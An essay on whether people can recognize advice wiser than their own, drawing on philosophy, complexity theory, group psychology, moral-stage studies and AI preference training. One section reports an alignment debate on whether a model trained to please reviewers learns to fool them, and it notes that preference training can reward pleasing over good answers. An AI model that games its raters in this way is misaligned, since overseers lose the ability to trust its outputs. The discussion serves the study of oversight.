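# Can people recognize advice wiser than they could have produced themselves?

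## What it means to recognize advice better than one's own

Some answers are easier to check than to find. A person who could never have solved a hard Sudoku can confirm within a minute or two that a completed grid obeys the rules, and plenty of people can follow a proof they would not have discovered. Advice may or may not work this way. People usually ask for advice because they cannot settle a matter themselves, and they have to judge the advice with the same understanding that left them stuck. Ancient Greek writers discussed this problem. It also concerns companies that build AI systems today, because they train and test those systems partly on people's ratings of the systems' answers.

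### A loan to a brother

In an invented case, a man's younger brother asks to borrow $4,000 for back rent. The man has lent him money twice and was not repaid either time. The man is married and could find the money with some discomfort. He asks whether he should lend it.

A typical rater, meaning an ordinary person of the kind who scores advice, might write this if she had to answer him herself:

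> No. He hasn't paid back either of the two loans you gave him, so you know he won't pay back this one. You don't owe him another. Tell him you love him but the answer is no, and don't let him change your mind.

A wiser adviser writes:

> Going by the last two times, you won't get this money back, so don't call it a loan. Decide with your wife what you could give away without resenting it. If that covers some of the rent, pay the landlord directly and tell your brother he owes you nothing. He may be avoiding you already because of the old debts, and another debt would make that worse. I can't tell whether rent is really the problem, so ask to see the landlord's letter. If he won't show you, or if he is gambling, give him nothing and offer to go with him to get help.

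And this answer only sounds wise:

> Every loan also involves trust, and only you can tell what that means for you. You can respect both your brother's path and your own limits. You will know what to do when you act from love rather than fear.

The wiser adviser separates helping the brother from lending to him, which the man had treated as the same thing. Her recommendation depends on a fact the man hasn't supplied, and she tells him what to do if that fact turns out to be unfavorable. She gives the wife a say and considers how the brother would see the debt. The wise-sounding answer is so general that it would apply equally well to an unrelated decision, such as whether to donate a kidney, and the man could follow it and either lend the money or refuse.

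The longer, practical answer is assumed to be the wisest of the three, but nothing in the wording proves it. A reader who has watched a relative drain a family's savings may prefer the flat refusal, and would be right about many brothers. Examples like this are also limited because readers who can see that one answer is wiser have already recognized it. The harder cases are those in which the better answer doesn't look better, and readers can't be expected to see the point just from reading one.

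### Production, recognition and the checking gap

Production is coming up with advice oneself. Recognition is seeing that someone else's advice is better than another piece of advice, or better than one's own. A rater is anyone who scores or ranks advice, whether its recipient, a study participant or a paid evaluator. If the rater who would have written the flat refusal reads the wiser answer and sees that it is better than hers, she has recognized something she did not produce. The checking gap is how much easier it is to recognize a good answer than to produce one. Machine learning researchers call it the generation-verification gap.

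*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap in AI models that write short fiction. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, a model's generative ability, G, is the average quality of a single draft. Its self-verification ability, V(N), is the average quality of the draft it picks after writing N drafts and ranking them itself. The model has a gap if V(N) > G for some N. Two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, chose among their own stories by comparing them in pairs, and the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, served as a proxy for true quality. The chosen stories beat single drafts more than half the time from N = 2 onwards. The advantage grew with N, and the larger model had the larger gap.

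This measure captures only part of what matters for wisdom. A person who drafts five replies to the man and sends the best one has a gap by this definition, even though she wrote all five. The gap doesn't show whether she would recognize a better reply that she could not have written in fifty attempts, which is harder to test.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) comes closer to it by sorting the gaps between producing and recognizing an answer into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. A factual gap is the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list; a computational gap is the difference between solving a problem and checking the solution. The paper's aesthetic example is Shakespeare, whose brilliance people recognize but cannot explain, let alone reproduce. It adds that language models have preferred stronger models' outputs to their own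 while being unable to match them. So recognition above one's own level does seem to happen in some domains. Shakespeare is a weaker example, though, because most people who admire him were taught to. The scheme has no separate category for advice. The loan case involves some facts (whether there is a landlord's letter) and some calculation, but the rest is hard to measure, much like the aesthetic cases.

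### Ranking answers, trusting an answer, trusting an adviser

People use "recognizing good advice" for at least three tasks, and a rater can manage one of them and fail at the others.

The easiest task is to rank two answers. Motwani and colleagues had their models compare drafts in pairs because a judge can often tell which of two drafts is better even when it could not score either one reliably. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point. It argues that anyone who can tell whether a single answer is correct can also pick the correct answer from a set, by testing each in turn. The reverse does not hold, because picking from a set relies on a guarantee that the set contains a correct answer. A rater who sees only the flat refusal and the wise-sounding answer can rank them and still not know whether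 the man should follow the one she ranks higher.

People can also rank advice using shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to guess the right option in multiple-choice tests from the options alone. It reached 83% on a test with two options per question, and 41% on another where blind guessing would score 10%. Right and wrong options evidently differ in ways that have little to do with the question. A human rater might similarly prefer whichever reply is calmer or more qualified, and be right fairly often, without thinking about the brothers or debts the advice concerns. This method fails when bad advice sounds wise.

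Judging whether a single answer is good enough to follow is harder than choosing between answers, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. When Chandak and colleagues tested language models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the models did much better at choosing among options than at judging each option separately, and their scores for separate judging were close to their scores for answering from scratch. Some of the drop came from strict scoring, which gave a model credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. Still, the advantage of checking over producing can be large when raters rank answers and much smaller when they judge each answer alone. It can even reverse when many answers are acceptable, because producing one of them may be easier than deciding whether any given answer is acceptable. Chandak and colleagues compare this to hitting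 a large dartboard, which is easier than drawing its exact edge. Most sensible people could give the man a passable reply, but they would need more thought to say which of a hundred replies are passable.

A rater who approves everything will approve all the wise advice too, so a test of this ability has to include bad advice. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving whichever verdict is more often right. They also point out that some wrong answers are much easier to reject than others, as "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London". A study of advice therefore needs bad advice that sounds wise, because one that offers raters only silly alternatives will overstate their ability. In another experiment, they taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then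 retrained them with a different answer. The models gave only the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to check answers, they accepted the old one as well. Similarly, a rater who approves both the refusal and the direct payment to the landlord has approved the better advice, but the man still does not know which to follow.

Recognizing that an adviser is wiser than oneself is different again, because it means judging a person or a system over many occasions, including those when one cannot assess the advice. Someone may rank the wiser answer above her own in the loan case and still have no good reason to defer to its writer next time. Someone else may know, after thirty years with his grandmother, that she has better judgment than he does, and still find her latest advice baffling. Her judgment could help him most when they disagree. If he takes only the advice that already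 convinces him, he will miss whatever she sees but cannot explain to him.

### A working account of wisdom

All of this requires some idea of what wisdom is. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a suite of abilities for solving intractable problems, which are problems that analytic techniques such as optimization can't solve. A problem can be intractable because the values in it share no common scale, because nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or because the situation is far outside anyone's experience. People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories, analogies, and sometimes formal procedures. These often conflict. For example, "family comes first" and "don't throw good money after bad" both apply to the brother, and neither includes a rule for when to follow the other.

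On this account, wisdom consists largely of managing such strategies, and Johnson and colleagues find that the main psychological models converge on four skills for doing so. Context sensitivity is noticing what makes this situation like or unlike others, such as whether the money is for rent or for gambling. Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know. Balancing interests means giving weight to everyone with a stake, here including the wife and the brother. Integrating perspectives means seeing the matter as each of them sees it and fitting those views together. People use these skills more to see the situation as clearly as possible than to find a single correct answer, so a rater has no correct answer to check the advice against. She does have some experience of the skills themselves, because most people show them at least now and then.

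Researchers disagree about whether wisdom also includes moral aims. In Johnson and colleagues' summary, the Berlin Wisdom Model describes expertise in important and difficult life matters, while Balance Theory requires that wise people use their skills for the common good. Most models make concern for others central. Johnson and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it is effective, since people who deal with the same partners repeatedly, or who have reputations to keep, often do best by looking after the common good. A shrewd adviser might show the man how to refuse in a way that leaves the brother feeling guilty and the rest of the family on the man's side. Raters who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether that advice was wise. To address this problem for AI systems, Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes that a panel write down in advance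 what counts as an adequate response, with several versions where reasonable assumptions differ. Cautious words and lists of affected people would earn nothing unless they changed the decision, so the wise-sounding answer would fail. He has not yet validated the scheme against real decisions.

### Hesiod, Aristotle and Machiavelli

In *Works and Days*, an early Greek poem of advice on farming and conduct, Hesiod ranks three kinds of men. The best considers everything himself and sees what will turn out better in the end. The man who listens to a good adviser is also good. The man who can neither think for himself nor take in what another tells him is "an unprofitable man". Hesiod addresses these lines to his brother Perses, who has come to him begging and whom he elsewhere in the poem refuses to give any more.

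Aristotle quotes the verses in *Nicomachean Ethics* while explaining who can profit from lectures on ethics. Students with a good upbringing already have the starting points or can easily get them, and he refers students who neither have them nor can get them to Hesiod. He thus adds a condition that the poem leaves out, which is that listeners must bring something to good counsel to benefit from it. Aristotle also holds that people judge well what they know, which is why he thinks young people, who lack experience of life, make poor students of ethics. He also observes that people conscious of their own ignorance admire those who proclaim "some great ideal that is above their comprehension". These people notice that an idea is beyond them, but that isn't enough for them to tell whether it is wise.

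According to Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), Zeno of Citium, the founder of Stoicism, rewrote the lines to rank the man who follows good advice above the man who finds everything out for himself. He reasoned that the discoverer only understands correctly, while the listener understands and also acts.

In *The Prince*, Machiavelli at first agrees with Hesiod, and says plainly that people can recognize what they could not have produced. Chapter 22 describes one kind of mind that understands things by itself, a second that appreciates what others understand, and a useless third that does neither. His example of the second kind is Pandolfo Petrucci, the ruler of Siena, whom everyone thought clever for having Antonio da Venafro as his minister. Machiavelli writes that a prince who lacks initiative may still know good from bad in what his servant says and does, so the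 servant cannot hope to deceive him.

In chapter 23, however, Machiavelli calls it an infallible rule that a prince who is not wise himself cannot be well advised. If an unwise prince has several counsellors, they will each pursue their own interests and give him conflicting advice, and he will be unable to correct or even understand them. The one exception is a prince who happens to let a single very prudent man govern him entirely, but that man would soon take the state from him. Machiavelli concludes that good counsel comes from the prince's own prudence, which counsel cannot give him.

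The chapters are consistent if Machiavelli counts the ability to recognize good counsel as a kind of wisdom. Chapter 22 supports this reading, since he there calls a prince wise for having picked capable servants. But then the infallible rule is nearly circular, because a prince who lacks wisdom is by definition one who cannot recognize good advice. If being wise means more than that, the rule contradicts Hesiod, whose good listener needs no great judgment of his own, and is hard to reconcile with the praise of Petrucci. The argument about conflicting counsellors still applies on either reading, because Machiavelli's prince has to choose among several advisers who disagree, whereas Hesiod gives his listener a good adviser without explaining how he found one.

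### Preference training

Developers of AI systems now face a version of the prince's problem. In preference training, people compare a model's two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers usually fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. For mathematics and programming, they can often use software to check the answers instead of relying on human opinion. Software can't check advice this way. Advice is one of the open-ended uses that make up 56.4% of what people do with language models, according to a 2025 estimate cited by Motwani and colleagues. If most raters prefer the flat refusal, training will push a model towards flat refusals, even if it could have written the wiser answer. Training can also make a model's answers more pleasing to raters without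 making the advice any better.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) states that a model cannot improve beyond its judge's ability to tell good answers from bad, but a simulation in the same paper suggests that even a mediocre judge is much better than none. If a judge's scores have a correlation ρ with true quality, and the judge picks the best of N candidates, the expected gain is ρ times a perfect judge's. With ρ = 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the simulated judge got 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. However, the simulated judge is equally unreliable at every level of quality. A human rater may be good at telling bad advice from decent advice but unable to tell decent advice from wise advice, and then more candidates would not help.

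## Why checking is easier than finding in mathematics and games, and what advice lacks

A person needs only the rules to check a Sudoku, and can check a champion's grid as reliably as a beginner's. People rating advice have no such rules. Mathematicians can say exactly when checking works as it does for Sudoku. Games vary more, and some moves are about as hard to judge as advice.

### Sudoku, NP and formal proofs

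In a standard Sudoku, each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. To check a completed grid, a person reads the nine cells in each of these 27 groups, which takes 243 looks, and confirms that the printed digits are unchanged. Finding the solution can take far more work. A puzzle with 50 empty cells can be filled in 9^50 ways, or about 5 × 10^47. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but on larger grids every known method can become impractically slow, while checking a grid of N cells takes only about 3N looks.

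Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in a reasonable number of steps, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For Sudoku, the question is whether a puzzle has a solution, and the evidence is a completed grid. Problems that a computer can solve within such a limit form the class P. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are outside P, and so are easier to check than to solve, but nobody has proved it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an example that internet security depends on. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and shows only the product, nobody can in practice recover the primes, but anyone given the primes can confirm in a split second that they are right.

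The definition of NP requires a quickly checkable proof only for "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but if the puzzle has none, there may be no short proof of that, and a doubter might have to rule out every possible way to fill the grid. Advice involves both kinds of claim. An adviser can support "the landlord will accept a direct payment" with one email from the landlord, but no single document supports "there is nothing important you have overlooked," because that claim is about everything the advice leaves out.

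Formal proofs are the clearest case of easy checking. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. For example, the author may write "B" after establishing "A" and "if A then B". A simple program can check the proof line by line, whatever the author's reasons for choosing that route. Most published proofs skip steps, however, so readers have to rely on their own understanding. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough for any map, until one of them found the flaw. Even a complete formal proof establishes only its final statement, and people still have to judge whether that statement answers their question.

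### A mate in three and a quiet sacrifice

In chess, checking a move is sometimes much easier than finding it and sometimes only slightly easier. Suppose a puzzle's author claims that White can force checkmate in three moves. The full solution gives White's first move, a second move for each possible Black reply, and a checkmating move for each Black reply after that. If Black always has 30 legal replies, a checker goes through 30 × 30 = 900 lines and confirms that each ends in mate. If White also has 30 choices each turn, a blind search would cover 30^5 sequences, or about 24 million. The checker needs to know only how the pieces move, but she needs the whole solution. If the author gives her just the first move, she has to find the rest herself and loses much of her advantage.

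At the 1953 Candidates tournament in Zurich, Tigran Petrosian moved a rook to a square where Samuel Reshevsky could capture it with a bishop, a less valuable piece. Petrosian wanted to block Reshevsky's advancing pawns and get his own knight to a good square. Nobody could confirm the move by listing replies, because the lines didn't end in mate or a clear gain, and the benefit would appear only many moves later. Strong players admire the move, but judging it takes the same understanding of chess as thinking of it. The game ended in a draw, so the result didn't show whether the move was good.

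Professional Go players had trouble judging a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in March 2016. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, AlphaGo placed a stone farther from the edge of the board than professionals had learned to play in such positions. Expert commentators thought at first that it might be a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. The stone proved useful later in the game, which AlphaGo won. The commentators could count a final score without error and played far better than almost anyone watching, but they couldn't see from the position that the move was good. The win is weaker evidence for the move than people often assume, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and might have won this one with an ordinary move.

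### Leike, Wentworth and Christiano

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how widely checking is easier than finding outside exact cases such as mathematics. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed having AI systems do much of the field's research while people evaluate it. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. For example, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and spectators can tell who is winning at sports they play badly. He also estimates that a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

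That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and real committees can also agree because they share a prejudice. Leike claims only that reviewers can recognize the kind of paper NeurIPS accepts, and he leaves open whether those papers advance knowledge. His point about spectators also has limits, since a spectator who judged by counting pieces would have underrated Petrosian.

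Leike names some exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements without a laboratory, so they judge them by how they feel after taking them, and the market often fills with poor products. Getting advice on a family loan is more like buying supplements than buying smartphones.

In the discussion of another of his posts, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike says he thinks people probably could not tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or even reject every bad one. Accepting a bad proposal is the worse error, because a developer who rejects too many good ones can generate more. He is more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistants to point out flaws can evaluate proposals better than they can write them.

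John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that a system trained to produce proposals that look good to reviewers will also learn to fool them. He expects proposals that are good and look good to be exponentially rarer than proposals that only look good, because they must meet an additional demanding condition. Paul Christiano, who helped develop preference training, replied that the same argument would imply that almost everything persuasive written by humans is bad. He thought fooling people is clearly easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that good work soon becomes easier when informed critics have time to look for holes. People who rate the loan advice after one reading are making a short evaluation.

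Wentworth (2022) argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people believe checking is easier than finding because they draw on a biased sample. They think of problems in NP, which are by definition the problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is about whether a computer program halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

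Several commenters on the post objected to the example. Christiano compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, and judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the person judging can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Other commenters said that whoever claims a program halts should supply a proof, and that the simplest halting programs are also simple to check, since a program with no loops or recursive calls has to stop. Wentworth was also comparing unequal tasks, because the writer needs to produce only one program while the checker has to handle every possible program.

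Wentworth replied that sending work back is less promising if its author may be looking for cases that will fool the checker. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. He added that when someone points out a security flaw in code, other people can usually confirm it, even if they would never have found it.

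One commenter suggested a better counterexample, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. A person can produce one by multiplying two primes, but someone else would have to factor a large number to check that it is of this kind. This is Cook's example with a different question. Checking is easy if the first person also hands over the primes, but practically impossible with only the product. The difficulty of checking therefore depends partly on what comes with the answer. In the loan case, the man can check the reasons the wiser adviser gives him, such as the two unpaid loans. If she also relies on a feel for proud younger brothers that she can't put into words, he gets her conclusion without that evidence.

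In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that he and Christiano differ mainly because Christiano thinks checking is generally easy. Wentworth thinks most things he buys have flaws that make his life worse, which he never notices because he doesn't know what to look for. He mentions chairs and desks that make his neck sore without his realizing why. Christiano didn't reply to the post, but others said it misrepresents him. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, pointed out that "checking is easier than producing" is a different claim from "checking is easy". A buyer may miss a refrigerator's flaws and still do much better buying one than building one. Another commenter observed that people can tell whether a chair is comfortable without knowing how to make one.

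Christiano had already taken a more limited view in a comment on Leike's post. He thinks recognizing good work is much easier than generating it in mathematics, physics and computer science, and less so where everything rests on complicated judgments, with alignment in between. Wentworth replied that the easy fields are those with robust definitions of what they study. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, likewise expects evaluation to be hardest where alignment research resembles philosophy, and thinks people have a worse record there.

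Shah's distinction explains why both sides are partly right about advice. Many people could pick better advice than they could write, as Leike and Christiano would expect, so the man could ask three friends and choose among their answers. But if all three overlook the same thing, he probably will too. If he were choosing a refrigerator, he could at least describe what he wants it to do. Even then, a commenter on Wentworth's post noted that people can't write down a formula that scores refrigerators by their own long-term values, so more computing power wouldn't help them check the choice, and a formula for scoring advice about a brother would be even harder to write.

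### When one correct person can convince a group

Social psychologists have studied a similar problem in groups, where a member who has found the answer must get the others to accept it. They call a task demonstrable to the extent that this member can show that the answer is right. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis listed four conditions for demonstrability:

1. The group agrees on a system of ideas within which to solve the problem, such as arithmetic.
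2. The group has enough information to solve it within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough about the system to recognize the correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

In a well-known puzzle, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. Many people say he makes $10, but he makes $20. Everyone accepts arithmetic, the puzzle gives all the prices, and anyone who can subtract will follow a group member who treats the two sales separately. But that member still has to speak up and be heard. Norman Maier and Allen Solem found in 1952 that in groups without a leader, a minority had little influence on the group's answers, even when the minority was right.

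If the conditions hold well enough, a group needs only one correct member to reach the right answer, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". In Laughlin's experiments, groups solving mathematical problems followed this pattern. On vocabulary questions and verbal analogies, a correct member generally needed at least one supporter. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone, about 76% of four-person groups will include someone who solves it, but only 35% will include at least two. A group that needs two correct members would therefore fail on more than half of the problems that at least one member had solved.

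In an experiment published in 1932, Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 people working alone and to five groups of four. The individuals solved 5 of their 63 puzzles and the groups 8 of their 15. Shaw attributed the difference to group members rejecting one another's bad suggestions. A later reanalysis showed that the groups could also have done better because four people are more likely than one to include an able solver. Even if so, for the group to adopt that person's answer, the others had to recognize that it was right or go along with it.

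In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) had four-person groups and sets of four people working alone try to work out a rule. The groups only matched the second-best of the four individuals in finding correct hypotheses, but they matched the best one in rejecting implausible ones. If one correct member had always been enough for a group to get the right answer, the groups should have matched the best individual on both. A likely reason for the difference is that everyone can see when a single example rules out a hypothesis, whereas a hypothesis that fits every example so far may still be wrong. People judging advice may likewise find it easier to agree on what is bad than on what is best.

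These studies show more clearly which answers groups adopt than why they adopt them. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, note that few researchers had watched the discussions directly, so it was unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions. The rest of the group might instead be yielding to someone who sounds sure. Nate Meikle, a business professor whose research Niccum (2022) describes in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, says that members use shortcuts to decide whom to listen to and may care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the right answer.

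Most of these tasks also had correct answers. *Group Problem Solving*, a teaching outline from the University of Oregon, separates such tasks from decisions that have only a preferred answer, and divides correct answers into objective ones and ones that experts define. Advice involves all three. Whether the brother owes rent is a fact, an experienced debt counselor might know how such loans usually end, and how much the man should sacrifice for his brother depends on what he cares about.

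### An air conditioner without the physics

A thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, isolates the third of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. Suppose someone sends the full design of an air conditioner to people living a thousand years ago. They might manage to build it, but nothing in the design would lead them to expect cold air, because they don't know that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it. They could check every joint against the drawing and still not know what the machine is for. A more detailed drawing wouldn't help, since they would still lack the physics.

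Advice can fail to convince for the same reason. The wiser adviser tells the man that his brother may be avoiding him because of the old debts. Someone who has owed money to a relative will probably see this at once, but someone who has always been the lender may think people avoid relatives out of selfishness, and will find the remark naive even though he understands every word. One sentence of explanation might change his mind, or he might need to have been in debt himself.

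The medieval builders could at least switch the machine on and feel the cold air, but they could still miss problems with it. Wentworth and Christiano debated portable air conditioners with a single hose, which cool the air in front of them and blow hot air out of the house. Warm air from outside then leaks in through gaps to replace the air blown out. An owner who feels cold air at the vent will think the machine is working, and may never learn how much of the cooling the leaks undo.

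### The loan advice against the conditions

Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make it easy to train AI systems on a task. People agree on what a good solution is, they can check one within seconds and many at the same time, the checks closely track quality, and solutions can differ by degrees instead of just passing or failing. Some tasks lack these properties even though proposing an answer is trivial. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, Wei notes, but finding out whether the diet is healthy would take years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics test. Piran proposes that a panel write down in advance what counts as an adequate response, and those criteria would be a partial answer key for advice.

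Wei's list includes being able to check many answers at once, which matters to AI developers but not to a man with one decision to make. The rest of Wei's list and Laughlin and Ellis's list together leave five conditions to apply to the loan advice.

Advice mostly lacks an agreed standard. The man may care most about his savings, his wife about no longer being asked, and the brother about keeping his home. Raters' own histories also influence their judgments. But people do share some standards. Hardly anyone would approve of advising the man to take the money from a joint account and hide it from his wife.

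The man has some of the information he needs to check the advice. He knows about the two earlier loans and can ask to see the landlord's letter, which would settle whether the rent is owed, but he can't look up whether his brother would feel insulted by a gift. A paid rater knows less, because she has only the man's message and can't phone the landlord. She may have to judge the sentence about the brother's shame without knowing anything else about him.

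**Speed of checking.** Reading the wiser answer takes less than a minute, and so does comparing it with what the man wrote. But it could take years to find out whether the advice was good, as with the diet. That is the point that matters most to him, and on it the advice fails this condition.

**Low noise.** The advice lacks this too, because its results depend partly on luck. The brother might find a job next week and repay a loan that the man was foolish to make, or he might lose his home even after a sensible gift. Raters' opinions come sooner, but they are noisy too. Leike reports that pairs of raters agreed about 70 to 80% of the time on the tasks that OpenAI's customers gave its models, less often than the NeurIPS committees agreed on the strongest papers.

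The parts of the advice that are easiest to check are those that depend on facts in the man's message. A rater can confirm there that his brother failed to repay two loans. If an adviser wrote that the brother had repaid one of them, or that the man could easily afford the money, she would catch the error in seconds. Because the man said he was married, she can also see that the flat refusal never mentions his wife. But she can notice that an answer ignores someone only if she knows that person exists. If the brother has a small daughter whom the man forgot to mention, all three answers leave her out, and nothing in them would alert the rater.

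A rater who finds no false statements and no one left out still has to weigh the considerations against each other. The flat refusal protects the couple's savings, and paying the landlord protects the brother's home. She can check that each answer provides the protection it is meant to, but that doesn't tell her which protection the man should give up.

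## How far above their own level people can judge

Psychologists have tested how far an argument can surpass a person's own reasoning before the person stops noticing the difference. Most used moral arguments, although researchers disagree about what makes one better than another. A few used questions with known correct answers, such as grammar questions.

### Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning

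The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about invented dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg ignored what people chose and sorted their reasons into six stages. People at Stage 1 reason about punishment, and people at Stage 2 about what each person stands to gain. At Stage 3 they care about being a good husband or friend in other people's eyes. Stage 4 reasoning is about law and social order, Stage 5 about rights and agreements that people could freely accept, and Stage 6 about universal principles of justice. Kohlberg believed that people everywhere go through the stages in this order, although many stop partway, and that each stage is a better way of reasoning than the one before. If he was right, researchers can place a person and an argument on the same scale, and see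 how the person judges arguments from stages above and below their own.

In 1969, James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg had people judge arguments from different stages. *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right* (Nisan and Koriat, 1989) reports that the participants rated higher-stage arguments as better and more convincing than lower-stage ones. The paper also describes a 1972 study in which Stage 5 arguments influenced Stage 4 children more than Stage 3 arguments did, although both were one stage away from the children's own reasoning.

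People can prefer an argument without understanding it, so researchers also asked participants to restate arguments in their own words, and checked whether each restatement stayed at the same stage. For example, the argument might be that Heinz should steal the drug because any fair agreement among citizens would put life before property. A participant who restates this as "people would think badly of him if he let her die" has turned it into Stage 3 reasoning. Lawrence Walker, Brian de Vries and Shelley Bichard summarized several such experiments in 1984. Participants generally preferred reasoning above their own stage and rejected reasoning below it, but they could accurately restate arguments from no more than one stage above their own.

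These experiments had weaknesses. When Rest asked 47 people in 1973 to rank statements from all six stages, he got no clear result, probably because he had so few participants. Walker and his colleagues complained that other researchers had left out some stages, and that people might prefer higher-stage statements because they used more complicated language. In their own study, they showed people pairs of statements from five stages and accounted for how difficult the language was. People still valued the higher-stage statements more.

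### Sorting nine reasons from simplistic to wise

The largest of these studies also comes closest to asking people to recognize wisdom. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) had 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students sort three sets of nine statements from "simplistic" to "wise". The statements in each set represented Stages 1 to 5 and the four steps between them. One set contained reasons for not stealing the drug, another contained reasons for stealing it, and the third contained reasons concerning a promise.

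Every statement in a set supported the same action, and participants were told to ignore whether they agreed with it. The statements in a set were also about the same length, and the higher-stage ones did not have significantly more complex sentences. Participants therefore couldn't do well just by choosing the conclusion they liked or the most elaborate wording.

Boom and colleagues calculated the correlation between each participant's order and Kohlberg's. A perfect match gives 1, and random sorting gives 0 on average.

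| Group | Participants | Average age | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch university students, 1998 | 275 | 23.4 | 0.59 |
| Dutch university students, 1999 | 278 | 20.7 | 0.53 |
| Russian students, grade 10 | 93 | 16.0 | 0.42 |
| Russian students, grade 8 | 103 | 14.0 | 0.34 |

These averages don't show where on the scale people went wrong. Boom and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that places the nine statements along a line to fit a group's sorting as closely as possible. The more often people swapped two statements, the closer together those statements end up on the line. For the university students, the positions rose clearly from Stage 1 to Stage 4 but did not change significantly from Stage 4 to Stage 5. For the high school students, the rise stopped at about Stage 3. Participants agreed most about the lowest statements. In every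 group, the Stage 1 statements most often got the lowest rank, whereas no single rank stood out for the highest statements.

Most participants also took a separate test of moral reasoning, which Boom and colleagues used to divide them into three groups, at about Stage 2/3, Stage 3 and Stage 3/4. On average, the groups' orderings correlated with Kohlberg's at 0.33, 0.48 and 0.62. Groups at higher stages could put statements in order further up the scale. Boom and colleagues concluded that people recognize the order "at least up to their own current stage of thinking".

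The pattern is clear only in the combined results of many people, whose separate mistakes partly cancel out. Only 2 of the 749 participants gave the same order in all three sets. A student who put the three lowest statements in the right order and shuffled the other six at random would average a correlation of 0.71 with Kohlberg's order. The university students averaged less than that, so individual students must often have put statements from well below Stage 4 in the wrong place.

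A high correlation can also be misleading. A student who ordered the lowest six statements perfectly but could not tell the top three apart, and so ordered them at random, would still average a correlation of 0.97. Someone testing raters might take that score as proof of excellent judgment.

This study seems to put the limit at a person's own stage, while the earlier ones put it above that. Part of the reason may be how the researchers measured the stage. Kohlberg interviewed people and scored the reasons they produced. Boom and colleagues used a separate test in which participants picked the ready-made answers closest to what they would say themselves. People who prefer reasoning above what they produce will probably score higher on such a test than in an interview, so a limit at the stage they pick could be the same as a limit somewhat above the stage they produce.

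### How people can prefer what they can't restate

People may understand an argument even if they can't restate it, because restating is a form of production. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) cites an experiment in which people could tell which of two problems had a solution without being able to find it. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) notes that a three-year-old follows grammatical rules she can't state. Similarly, the rater who would have written the flat refusal might be unable to explain why the wiser answer is better but still respond to what makes it better.

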